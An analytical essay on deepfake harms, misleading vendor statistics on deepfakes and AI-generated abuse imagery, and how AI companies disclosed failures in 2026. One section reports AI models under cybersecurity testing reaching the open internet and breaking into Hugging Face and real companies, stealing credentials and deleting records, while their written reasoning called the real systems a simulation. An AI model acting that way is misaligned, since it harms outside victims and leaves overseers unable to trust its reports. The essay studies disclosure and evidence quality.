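A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. Security firms sell tools for detecting deepfakes. Academic researchers, most of whom have nothing to sell, have published hundreds of papers on the same problem. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) compares what those researchers worked on with the harm deepfakes have caused. It concludes that researchers prepared for fake videos of politicians and celebrities, while most of the harm came from sexual images made without consent, phone scams with cloned voices, and manipulated media shared in private messages.

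### What researchers worked on

Raza collected 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and wrote keyword rules that sorted them by the threat described in the title and abstract. Of these, 49 were surveys or other papers not tied to a particular threat. The other 389 divide very unevenly:

| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of faces, which Raza labels "public-figure" | 276 | 71.0% |
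| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images of private people | 1 | 0.3% |
| Media passed through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Raza also examined 13 benchmarks, the standard collections researchers use to compare their detectors. Ten contain fake faces, three combine sound with video, and none covers sexual images or live calls.

The "public-figure" label is too broad. Raza applies it to any paper that tests mainly on the ten usual face benchmarks, but describes only two of them as showing public figures or celebrities. Several of the others use actors. A method for spotting a swapped face might also work on a private person's face, though Raza found no paper that had tested a face detector on sexual images. The 71% therefore measures how much researchers studied fake faces, rather than their concern about politicians.

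The count of one paper on sexual images is probably too low. Raza's search found few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where such work is more likely to appear. It also required a phrase such as "deepfake" or "non-consensual intimate", so it would miss a paper on AI-generated child abuse imagery that used other words. Even so, the true share would reach 10% only if the search had missed about 42 papers on sexual images.

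### Five sources on harm

No single source records all the harm from deepfakes, so Raza combined five:

| Source | What it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaint data | Fraud that used synthetic media | Mostly American; many victims never report; older reports hid voice scams in the totals for business email fraud |
| Internet Watch Foundation | AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery | Finds mostly material on the open web or reported in Britain |
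| AI Incident Database | Details of named cases | Editors choose the cases, so it can't show how common they are |
| Academic surveys of victims | Sexual abuse involving technology | The main work cited is a 2018 review that predates most deepfakes |
| News reports | Major incidents | Journalists favour striking cases |

These sources variously count complaints, images, victims and dollars, so their figures can't be added together. Raza claims only that they show the direction of the harm, which they do for sexual images. Nothing in them suggests that fake political videos have harmed a comparable number of people.

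However, Raza applies a stricter test to political videos. A sexual image counts as harm in itself, but a political video counts only if it changed the result of an election, so one that deceived millions of voters without changing the winner would not count. Raza found no documented case of a video changing the result in the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union. The test also covers only video, which excludes the best-known candidate for a deepfake that influenced an election, a sound recording released just before Slovakia voted in 2023.

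The evidence on fraud is weaker than Raza suggests. The FBI's 2025 total for losses in AI-related complaints, given earlier, was below $1 billion, whereas Raza writes that reported losses from synthetic-media fraud are in the billions.

### How to get a rise of 3,000%

Companies that check customers' identities for banks and other businesses publish much more dramatic figures. These are counts of attempted fraud, unlike the loss forecasts discussed earlier. One of the most quoted, a 3,000% increase in deepfakes in 2023, comes from Onfido (2023). The company announced the 31-fold rise in the same press release as the launch of its Fraud Lab, which makes synthetic attacks to train its detectors.

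Onfido did not say how many deepfakes it had found in either year, so the 3,000% increase could be a rise from 2 to 62 or from 2,000 to 62,000. The starting number was probably small, because *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (Koch, 2025), written for the company that had since bought Onfido, dates the first deepfake attempt the company saw to 2021.

The count also depends on how many people the company checks and how good its detector is. Suppose that 100 in every million identity checks involve a deepfake, year after year. In the first year a company makes one million checks and its detector catches 2% of the deepfakes, so it counts 2. In the second year its customers double and it makes two million checks, which include 200 deepfakes. An improved detector catches 31% of them, so the company counts 62. It can truthfully announce a 3,000% increase in the deepfakes it detected, although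 deepfakes are no more common.

Onfido adjusted its data for changes in its clients and their industries, so new customers probably explain little of its increase. It did not mention adjusting for better detection, although it announced in the same release that the Fraud Lab had helped raise its detection rate for biometric fraud, which includes fake faces, ninefold in six months. If that improvement had applied to deepfakes throughout the second year but not the first, a 3.4-fold rise in attempts would have produced a 31-fold rise in detections. The improvement probably covered only part of the second year, so attempts may have risen by more. For its detection rate to rise ninefold, Onfido must previously have been catching 11% or less of this fraud.

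The figure later appeared in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The entry, *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), treats Onfido's announcement as an incident that had "directly led to harm". But Onfido had counted attempts, many of which it presumably stopped. Koch denies that deepfakes will cause a "fraud apocalypse", but this reassurance also serves a seller's interests, since one of Koch's reasons is that the company's products already work.

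Another identity-verification company, Sumsub (2024), announced in May 2024 that deepfakes were surging in countries with elections that year. Its data came from identity checks, which have no obvious connection with voting. Its figures didn't fit the claim either, since they showed deepfakes falling in Britain, Ireland, Croatia and Lithuania, which were holding elections, and rising by 2,800% in China, which was not.

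Many of the national increases seem to start from very small numbers. Of the 18 in the announcement, eight are exact multiples of 100%, including 500% for Mexico, 1,000% for Hong Kong and 3,000% for Bulgaria. Any increase from a single case is a multiple of 100%, compared with only about one in 100 increases when a country starts with hundreds of cases. Sumsub may have rounded some of the figures, but it gave Turkey's as 1,533%, which would fit a rise from 3 cases to 49. It may instead have calculated the increases from small rounded percentages, such as 0.1% and 1.1% of all checks, rather than from case counts. The rounding alone could then greatly change the result.

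Sumsub's worldwide numbers are more solid. Carrier Management (2024) reports that deepfakes made up 7% of the more than three million fraud attempts Sumsub analysed for 2024, or about 210,000, and had increased fourfold in a year. AAP's *APAC Deepfake Incidents Surge 1530% in the Past Year* reports a tenfold increase the year before. If Sumsub counted the same way throughout, it found about 5,000 deepfakes in 2022, too many for random variation to explain the worldwide rise. Better detection or new customers could still explain part of it. Forged documents remained far more common, at 50% of attempts.

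In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator asked the government about a tenfold rise in deepfake scams, citing a study that was apparently Sumsub's. *LCQ9*, the government's written reply, says the police had received three cases of deepfake fraud since the start of 2023. *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, from the city's anti-fraud centre (ADCC), implies that there were about 44,500 fraud cases of all kinds in 2024. The legislator had mistaken a rise in blocked attempts for a rise in scams. When a company blocks a fake face during an identity check, there is no victim to go to the police, so the study and the police count can both be right.

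Such announcements continue. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by Shufti, which also sells identity checks.

### Arup and the victims who cannot pay

One of Hong Kong's three cases was the most famous deepfake fraud so far. In January 2024 an employee of Arup, a London design and engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee joined a video call in which every other participant was fake, then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024).

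Raza lists the case under real-time fraud, but the police found that the fraudsters had recorded the video in advance and that the employee had no real interaction with them. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by text message. Calling the real chief financial officer would have exposed the fraud without any detector. Arup told the South China Morning Post that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or operations. The company had reason to play down the damage, but with more than 18,000 employees it could probably absorb the loss.

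Cases like this are rare but expensive. Arup's loss was about 2% of all fraud losses in Hong Kong in 2024. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the city's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025, worth HK$145 million, also involved a deepfake. A bank or large company may therefore have good reason to buy protection even if the growth figures in the advertisements are worthless.

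The victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly private individuals, many of them schoolchildren. In August 2024 South Korea discovered that pupils at more than 500 schools had been targeted, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Raza puts the number of victims in the thousands, but a news headline in Raza's references gives the education ministry's count as 799 students and 31 teachers, which could include only the cases the ministry knew about.

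| | Deepfake fraud on companies | Sexual deepfakes of women and children |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for protection | Banks, employers and other businesses | Online platforms, charities and governments; rarely the victim |
| Who investigates | Police, the company and its bank | Police, schools, platforms and charities' hotlines |
| Who publishes | Security vendors, police and the business press | Charities, researchers and journalists |

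There is some commercial demand for protection against image abuse. Amazon, for example, offers businesses a scanning tool made by the child-protection organisation Thorn. But the customers are platforms that want to keep illegal files off their services, not victims such as a girl whose classmates have made a fake picture of her.

Public statistics can show the same focus on financial crime. The Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. According to the government's *LCQ21*, they keep none on blackmail with pornographic images, although more than a hundred people received such threats in November 2024, with crudely altered images. None of them lost money. The police have nothing to sell, so a commercial motive cannot explain the gap in their figures.

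### Counting AI-generated abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, publishes some of the best data on AI-generated imagery. Its most quoted figure is a 260-fold increase in videos in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* contains enough numbers to set that rise beside others from the same two years:

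| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI-generated images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |
| AI-generated still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |

The 2024 figures for all items and for still images were calculated by subtraction from the IWF's two-year total. The number of videos rose from almost nothing just as new video models became freely available, and the IWF thinks some offenders may have switched from images to video. Videos are also more likely to show the most severe abuse, so a total that counts images and videos equally can understate the change. Still, a reader who knows only the 260-fold figure will badly misjudge the overall growth. Raza makes the same mistake as readers of Onfido's press release by using the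 figure as evidence that harm is increasing much faster than research.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that AI accounted for 1% of the 449,298 criminal images recorded in 2025, and that girls appeared in 97% of the AI images. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts AI's share of criminal videos at about 5%. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One offender can also make many images of the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many children were victimized.

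Children's own reports depend less on where analysts search. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), a confidential British service received 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 in which a child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. The child decides whether to call an image fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 2026 reports was illegal, but that does not show that AI made it. Both totals omit children who do not know about the service or are too ashamed to use it.

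American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. US technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. According to NCMEC, reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. When the figure for the first half of 2025 reached 485,000, the New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated images.

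Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and none concerned AI-generated images. The company had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse material. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different reasons. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have shown abuse. An NCMEC official quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that Amazon's reports contained almost no information about where the data came from.

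The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg journalists asked Amazon what the reports meant. By then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the New York Times story. Amazon gained nothing from the error, which made its AI products look unusually dangerous. NCMEC depends partly on donations and might benefit from public alarm, but it has since separated Amazon's reports from the rest, which makes its headline number less impressive.

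NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down most of the remaining 400,000 or so reports from 2025. More than 7,000 involved users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material, about 0.5% of the 1.5 million reports. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it, and 145,000 concerned people who had used AI to alter existing abuse files. In 133,000 cases, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played. Pfefferkorn, writing before NCMEC published this breakdown, concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material. That goes too far, because reports from sources other than Amazon still rose about sixfold, though wider scanning could have caused some of the rise.

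### Why research followed a different threat

Commercial incentives explain the gaps in academic research less well than those in threat reports, because university researchers don't lose sales by studying deepfakes of schoolgirls rather than politicians. These incentives may explain part of the research on fake voices, most of which follows a series of contests on protecting automatic speaker verification, the technology that lets a bank recognise a customer by voice. Banks buy such systems, unlike grandparents who get a call from a fake grandchild. But the contests also gave researchers free recordings, which would have attracted them regardless of commercial interest.

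Raza puts more weight on habit. Reviewers can easily compare a new detector with older ones if it is tested on a familiar benchmark. A student who studies scam calls must first build a collection of recordings and then persuade reviewers that it is a fair test. Habit can explain why researchers kept working on faces, but not why they started.

Access to data explains the overall pattern best. Researchers can download videos of actors and celebrities, but they cannot lawfully collect child abuse imagery, and sharing other sexual deepfakes would repeat the harm to the victims. Phone companies and police hold most recordings of scam calls. These limits would lead to many papers on faces and recorded voices and very few on sexual images or live calls, which is what Raza found.

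Fear about elections probably contributed to the focus on faces too. The term "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography of celebrities in 2017, so sexual abuse was part of the problem from the beginning. But an influential legal article soon drew attention to dangers for democracy and national security, and a fake video of a president is more likely to make international news than a fake picture of a pupil. The alarm before the 2024 elections cannot have started the trend, since work on faces was already the largest category in every year from 2017.

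Perhaps political deepfakes did little damage because people had prepared for them. Raza doubts this because journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the best-known fakes, usually without a detector, and because platforms have published no evidence that they used detectors widely enough to protect several national elections. Raza also asks for examples of fakes that detectors suppressed before they could do harm. This is unfair because a forger who expects to be caught may never make the video, which leaves no example to cite. Warnings to voters and threats of prosecution may also have helped, in which case the preparations were worthwhile but research on detectors would not deserve the credit.

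Even if Raza is right about where the harm is, research on detection should not necessarily be divided in the same proportions. A detector could warn someone during a call that a voice is probably synthetic, and Raza sensibly proposes work on this. Detection would do much less for a girl whose classmates already know that the picture of her is fake. Raza replies that AI has greatly increased the scale of such abuse, which is true but does not show that detecting AI would reduce it. Raza's plan for sexual images accordingly includes tools that help victims find copies and get platforms to remove them.

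## What AI companies disclose about flaws in their own systems

A company can sell protection against an outside attacker it publicises, but disclosing a flaw in its own product loses it sales and can bring lawsuits and new regulation. Vendors therefore tend to over-report other people's attacks and under-report their own failures.

A company can keep the public from learning about flaws in its AI systems by hiding the ones it finds or by not looking for them. Not looking costs less, and it leaves the company with no findings to conceal.

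### Where outsiders can report a flaw

Companies often learn of flaws from outside researchers, if those researchers have somewhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Vendors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explains how to report AI flaws, and usually which ones count |
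| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accepts reports of security flaws but does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Offers no way to report anything (96 vendors) or refuses reports about AI (7) |

The label "restrictive" mostly reflects the lack of a channel rather than a refusal, since 96 of those 103 vendors have none. Many may be young companies that have not set one up yet. Companies that develop models did much better, with only 8% lacking a channel.

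Vendors that mention AI flaws accept reports of some kinds more often than others. They invite reports in nine of the ten mentions of model extraction (stealing or copying the vendor's model), but in only 10 of 22 mentions of harmful or insecure output and 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Vendors seem keener to hear about threats to their own property than about harm to the public. But every policy that mentions unauthorised access to data accepts reports of it, so self-interest is not the whole explanation. Vendors also argue that reward schemes are for bugs an engineer can fix, and that nobody can fix harmful answers one at a time. That is a fair reason not to pay for reports of harmful answers, which eight vendors, including OpenAI, accept through a separate channel without a reward.

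Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They conclude that vendors and academics concentrate on technical vulnerabilities while most public incidents concern harmful content. By their count, however, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of incidents, the largest group but not a majority. Only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content.

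The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. The database depends heavily on news stories, and an offensive answer makes a better story than a security hole that a company has quietly repaired. The academic papers came from four security conferences, where technical work is bound to dominate. Piao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their study also measures whether companies are willing to receive reports of flaws, not whether they tell the public about them, and a company could pay for many reports without publishing any.

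### Risks in annual filings

Companies publicly traded in the United States must by law list their most significant risks in an annual filing, and regulators or shareholders can sue them over omissions. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for the years 2020 to 2024. The share that named AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%.

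The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. Much of the language was so general that almost any company could have used it. The largest technology companies tended to blame misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating risks. Meta, for example, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities.

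A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers have reason to list everything. In 2024, 26% of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description. The rise to 43% is good evidence that lawyers now think AI should be listed as a risk, but little evidence of how many companies have found flaws. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among the 50 companies, since neither had publicly traded shares.

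### Four failures that became public in 2026

More specific information came from four cases at Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Failure | Who found it | Who published first | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, 14 August | Its own schedule of risk reports |
| Claude entered real companies' systems during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | A similar disclosure by OpenAI |
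| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July | The victim's own announcement |
| Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems | Cathedral, though Anthropic says it noticed some of the activity first | The Washington Post, 26 October | A draft report that the newspaper had seen |

### Eleven months without filters

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic relied on outside firms to vet them. The company concedes that many of those firms could not have screened out someone with dangerous intentions.

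The 133 million exchanges include all use, about 2,700 per person or eight a day, and most were presumably routine work. To look for misuse, Anthropic had a Claude model check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

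The check on red-teaming was limited. A person whose job is to ask dangerous questions can use that job as an excuse for asking them. If 20 of the 378 conversations had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had a nearly one in five chance of missing them all. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag, which Anthropic could estimate by checking the red-teaming records to see how many of the testers' deliberately dangerous conversations the model caught.

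Anthropic appears to have published all this by choice. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the 186-page document is part of a series published every three to six months. Anthropic lists the policy behind the series among its voluntary commitments, although some governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents. Because of this schedule, the public learned of the gap about four months after it had closed.

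The February report came out while the filters were still off, and it rated the risk as very low. Anthropic now says the rating should have been low rather than very low, because it had overlooked the contractors' platforms. It adds that the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind remain undetected.

The August report discloses another failure, which Anthropic learned of from an outsider's tip. A few contractors had used models without permission, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the biological filters. This may be the incident described in Jungco (2026), *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, a 22 April article in which Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorized access through a supplier. If so, the press reported it nearly four months before the risk report did.

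Anthropic withheld one other incident completely. It had asked Claude to compare a draft of the report with internal documents and messages, and it published Claude's criticisms. One was that the missing incident was among the most informative about how the models behave, and that Anthropic could have described it in general terms. Publishing that criticism was candid, but a review by the company's own product is not independent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of these reports but had not demanded one.

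### Models under test on the open internet

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had reached the internet during a test of their hacking ability and searched for the answers to the test.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during similar tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

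OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once it knew, because Hugging Face was already investigating in public. Anthropic had more choice, but it had to tell the affected organisations, and any of them could then have gone to the press. It therefore risked less by publishing than it seems, and OpenAI's example reduced the risk further. Anthropic's post ends with a list of differences between its case and OpenAI's, most of which make Anthropic look better.

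Anthropic found the break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is hard to interpret because the total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic did not say how often it did. If only 1,000 runs had a working connection, for example, the rate among them would be one in 167. The number of victims also depends on who counts as a victim. Fifteen real systems ran a malicious program that one of the models had published, but Anthropic counts only the security company whose systems the model then entered.

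Both companies later revised their first accounts. The corrections are in a longer assessment by Anthropic (2026) and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its earlier updates:

| Subject | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: number of incidents | Three | Four, including one from January 2026 that the first search missed |
| Anthropic: cause | Closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models | Biased reasoning and recklessness by the models |
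| Anthropic: the newest model | Stopped when it realised the target was real | May have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode |
| Anthropic: worst damage | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data | Also bulk downloading of user data and deletion of records |
| OpenAI: other services affected | None mentioned | Accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests |
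| OpenAI: detection | Its security team discovered the activity | Another internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May |

All of these changes made the failures look worse. This is partly to be expected, since a longer investigation can add incidents but rarely removes them. The change in Anthropic's explanation is more informative. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The July explanation was the one that suited Anthropic best, but the company corrected it publicly, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to mislead.

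Preparing files for a review by METR, an outside evaluator, led Anthropic to find the fourth incident before the review had begun. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The search also found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked, but its designers already knew what those cases looked like.

OpenAI released details more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account a few days later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, according to a second Fortune article (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

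Hugging Face had less to lose from disclosure. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the case to argue that AI safety needs openness and broad access, a position that suits a company whose business depends on people sharing models openly.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October, Cathedral, a company that gains when Anthropic looks insecure, claimed to have hacked it. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had seen. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages. According to Anthropic, that figure leaves out several earlier days in which Cathedral tried and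 failed to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents got in through business software from other suppliers.

Cathedral wants the break-in to look large and Anthropic wants it to look small, so the points they agree on are well supported. Both say the agents entered internal business systems, and Anthropic confirmed that these included parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These systems held contact details for some customers and basic records of some user accounts.

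In their argument about severity, Anthropic and Cathedral are partly addressing different questions. Anthropic emphasises what the agents reached. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, reports Anthropic's statement that the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the models themselves. Cathedral emphasises the implication that ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced companies, a warning that a limited break-in can support.

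Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about facts. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke some rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and did not fully disclose what its agents had done. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic also says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Outsiders would need both companies' logs to settle these points.

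The Post asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, to read the draft. Stamos thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but he acknowledged that every company finds this difficult. Cognition competes with Anthropic in selling AI coding tools, but Stamos had less at stake than either party.

Anthropic told federal officials about the break-in. It is unclear whether the company would have told the public if the Post had not had the draft.

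### Whether candour pays

Frank disclosure can improve a company's reputation. The newsletter writer thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), came away with a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check for such omissions. thezvi also noted that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins during its tests until it checked because of OpenAI's case.

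Some admissions also advertise the product, as Anthropic's warning about Mythos did. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented", attributed it to state-of-the-art hacking ability, and in the same statement invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The disclosure that Claude's filters had been off does not promote the product, so it is better evidence of candour.

Disclosure also has drawbacks for the company. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, was accurate but blunter than Anthropic's own. The article also says that the models broke out of an isolated environment, whereas Anthropic had said that the connection was already open. A public account can also matter in court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations using AI agents that such incidents can affect when they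 must notify others and what they may have to prove in later proceedings. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, though their disclosures may not be the reason.

The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This could mean that rivals' filters worked, that they failed and nobody noticed, or that companies noticed failures and didn't disclose them. A reader who judges companies by counting published failures will rate those that missed or didn't disclose their failures above Anthropic.

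Suppose two developers each suffer 20 serious failures in a year. One searches thoroughly, finds 15 and publishes 12, while the other barely searches, finds 4 and publishes 1. The first developer looks far less safe, although the two are equally unsafe. If customers choose by the published counts, the careful developer loses business and has a reason to search less. Forcing both companies to publish everything they found would make the comparison 15 against 4, which is still badly misleading.

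To protect themselves by treating a company's silence as a bad sign, customers would need to know whether the company had looked for flaws. Anthropic's report that it found nothing else as serious carries some weight because the company said it had searched 481 million records and described its method. If a developer has published neither its failures nor its searches, customers can't tell whether it has been safe, careless or secretive.

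## What sources outside the vendors show

Some organisations that have nothing to sell keep records of AI misuse that consist largely of vendors' claims. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents listed Onfido's announcement about deepfakes as an incident, and it has done the same with two annual threat reports from the security firm CrowdStrike. The entries are *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises*, for the 2025 report, and *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, for the 2026 one. The OECD labels the summary and reasoning in both entries as AI-generated and asks readers not to treat them as its official views. The reasoning in the 2026 entry moves from actions that "can lead to harm" to "realized harm" without naming a victim. Each entry also counts a report on many attacks as a single incident, so the monitor's total depends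 partly on how often CrowdStrike publishes.

MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods has an entry for GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques, all citing the same source, apparently Anthropic's own report. MITRE is a little more cautious than that report, calling the attackers "likely" linked to China. The entry gives defenders common terms for describing the method, but a reader could easily mistake a detailed table from a non-profit organisation for confirmation. Verizon's reuse of Anthropic's figures on banned accounts does not confirm those figures either.

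CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from a Washington think tank, argues that AI is mainly making existing methods faster and cheaper, but much of its evidence comes from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. For example, it cites CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. As in MIT's withdrawn ransomware paper, the label describes the attackers, not the attacks. If CrowdStrike counted every attack by any group it knew to use AI, the total would rise whenever it learned that another group had used AI.

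### Why three citations can be one piece of evidence

A reader may find GTG-1002 in MITRE's catalogue, the CSIS article and a security firm's annual review, but all three rely on Anthropic, so together they amount to one piece of evidence. Each repetition should barely change the reader's confidence in Anthropic's account, because MITRE and the others would have written much the same if Anthropic had been mistaken.

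With the invented numbers used earlier, an announcement from a firm eager to publish raises belief in a threat from 20% to 27%. Announcements from three such firms that each discovered the threat separately would raise it to 46%. If two organisations just copy the first firm's claim, belief stays at 27%. A repetition adds evidence only if the organisation repeating the claim checked it first and would have dropped it if the check had failed.

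The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, which leads to different errors because journalists prefer what is new. Suppose that AI agents carry out 50 break-ins in one year and newspapers cover 20 of them. The next year there are 1,000, but the subject is no longer new and newspapers cover only 15. A database built from those stories would show break-ins falling by a quarter when they had increased twentyfold.

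The worst case on record can also mislead, because it tends to get worse as AI use grows, even if the risk per use stays the same. The worst of 10,000 incidents will usually be worse than the worst of 100. Trout and colleagues see a sign of growing severity in the progression from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. They may be right, but AI use also grew enormously over those years.

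### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can read criminals' conversations without relying on a vendor. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, has collected more than 100 million posts about hacking and fraud from forums and chat channels. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched this collection for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others. Other academics can apply for the data and repeat the work.

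The 97,895 threads are not all about AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers used a language model to sort the threads, and it classified only 2,603 (2.7%) as being about programming or hacking with AI. About a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant.

Criminals were using AI mostly in schemes that already depended on automation, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and romance scams. AI helped people who could already program, usually with ordinary code, while novices got little out of it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in model.

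Security companies had publicised chatbots designed for crime, such as WormGPT. On the forums, many people asked for free access to these chatbots, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one, who had been selling it, admitted that anyone could get the same results by bypassing ChatGPT's safety rules.

The study also supports one claim that benefits AI developers, which is that safeguards hinder criminals. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues are openly critical of the AI industry, so their conclusion is more persuasive than the same conclusion from OpenAI or Anthropic.

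They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of these closely. From January 2026, criminals had adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate businesses had, but they still used it mainly for ordinary code. The researchers found no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime. They advise governments and companies not to panic.

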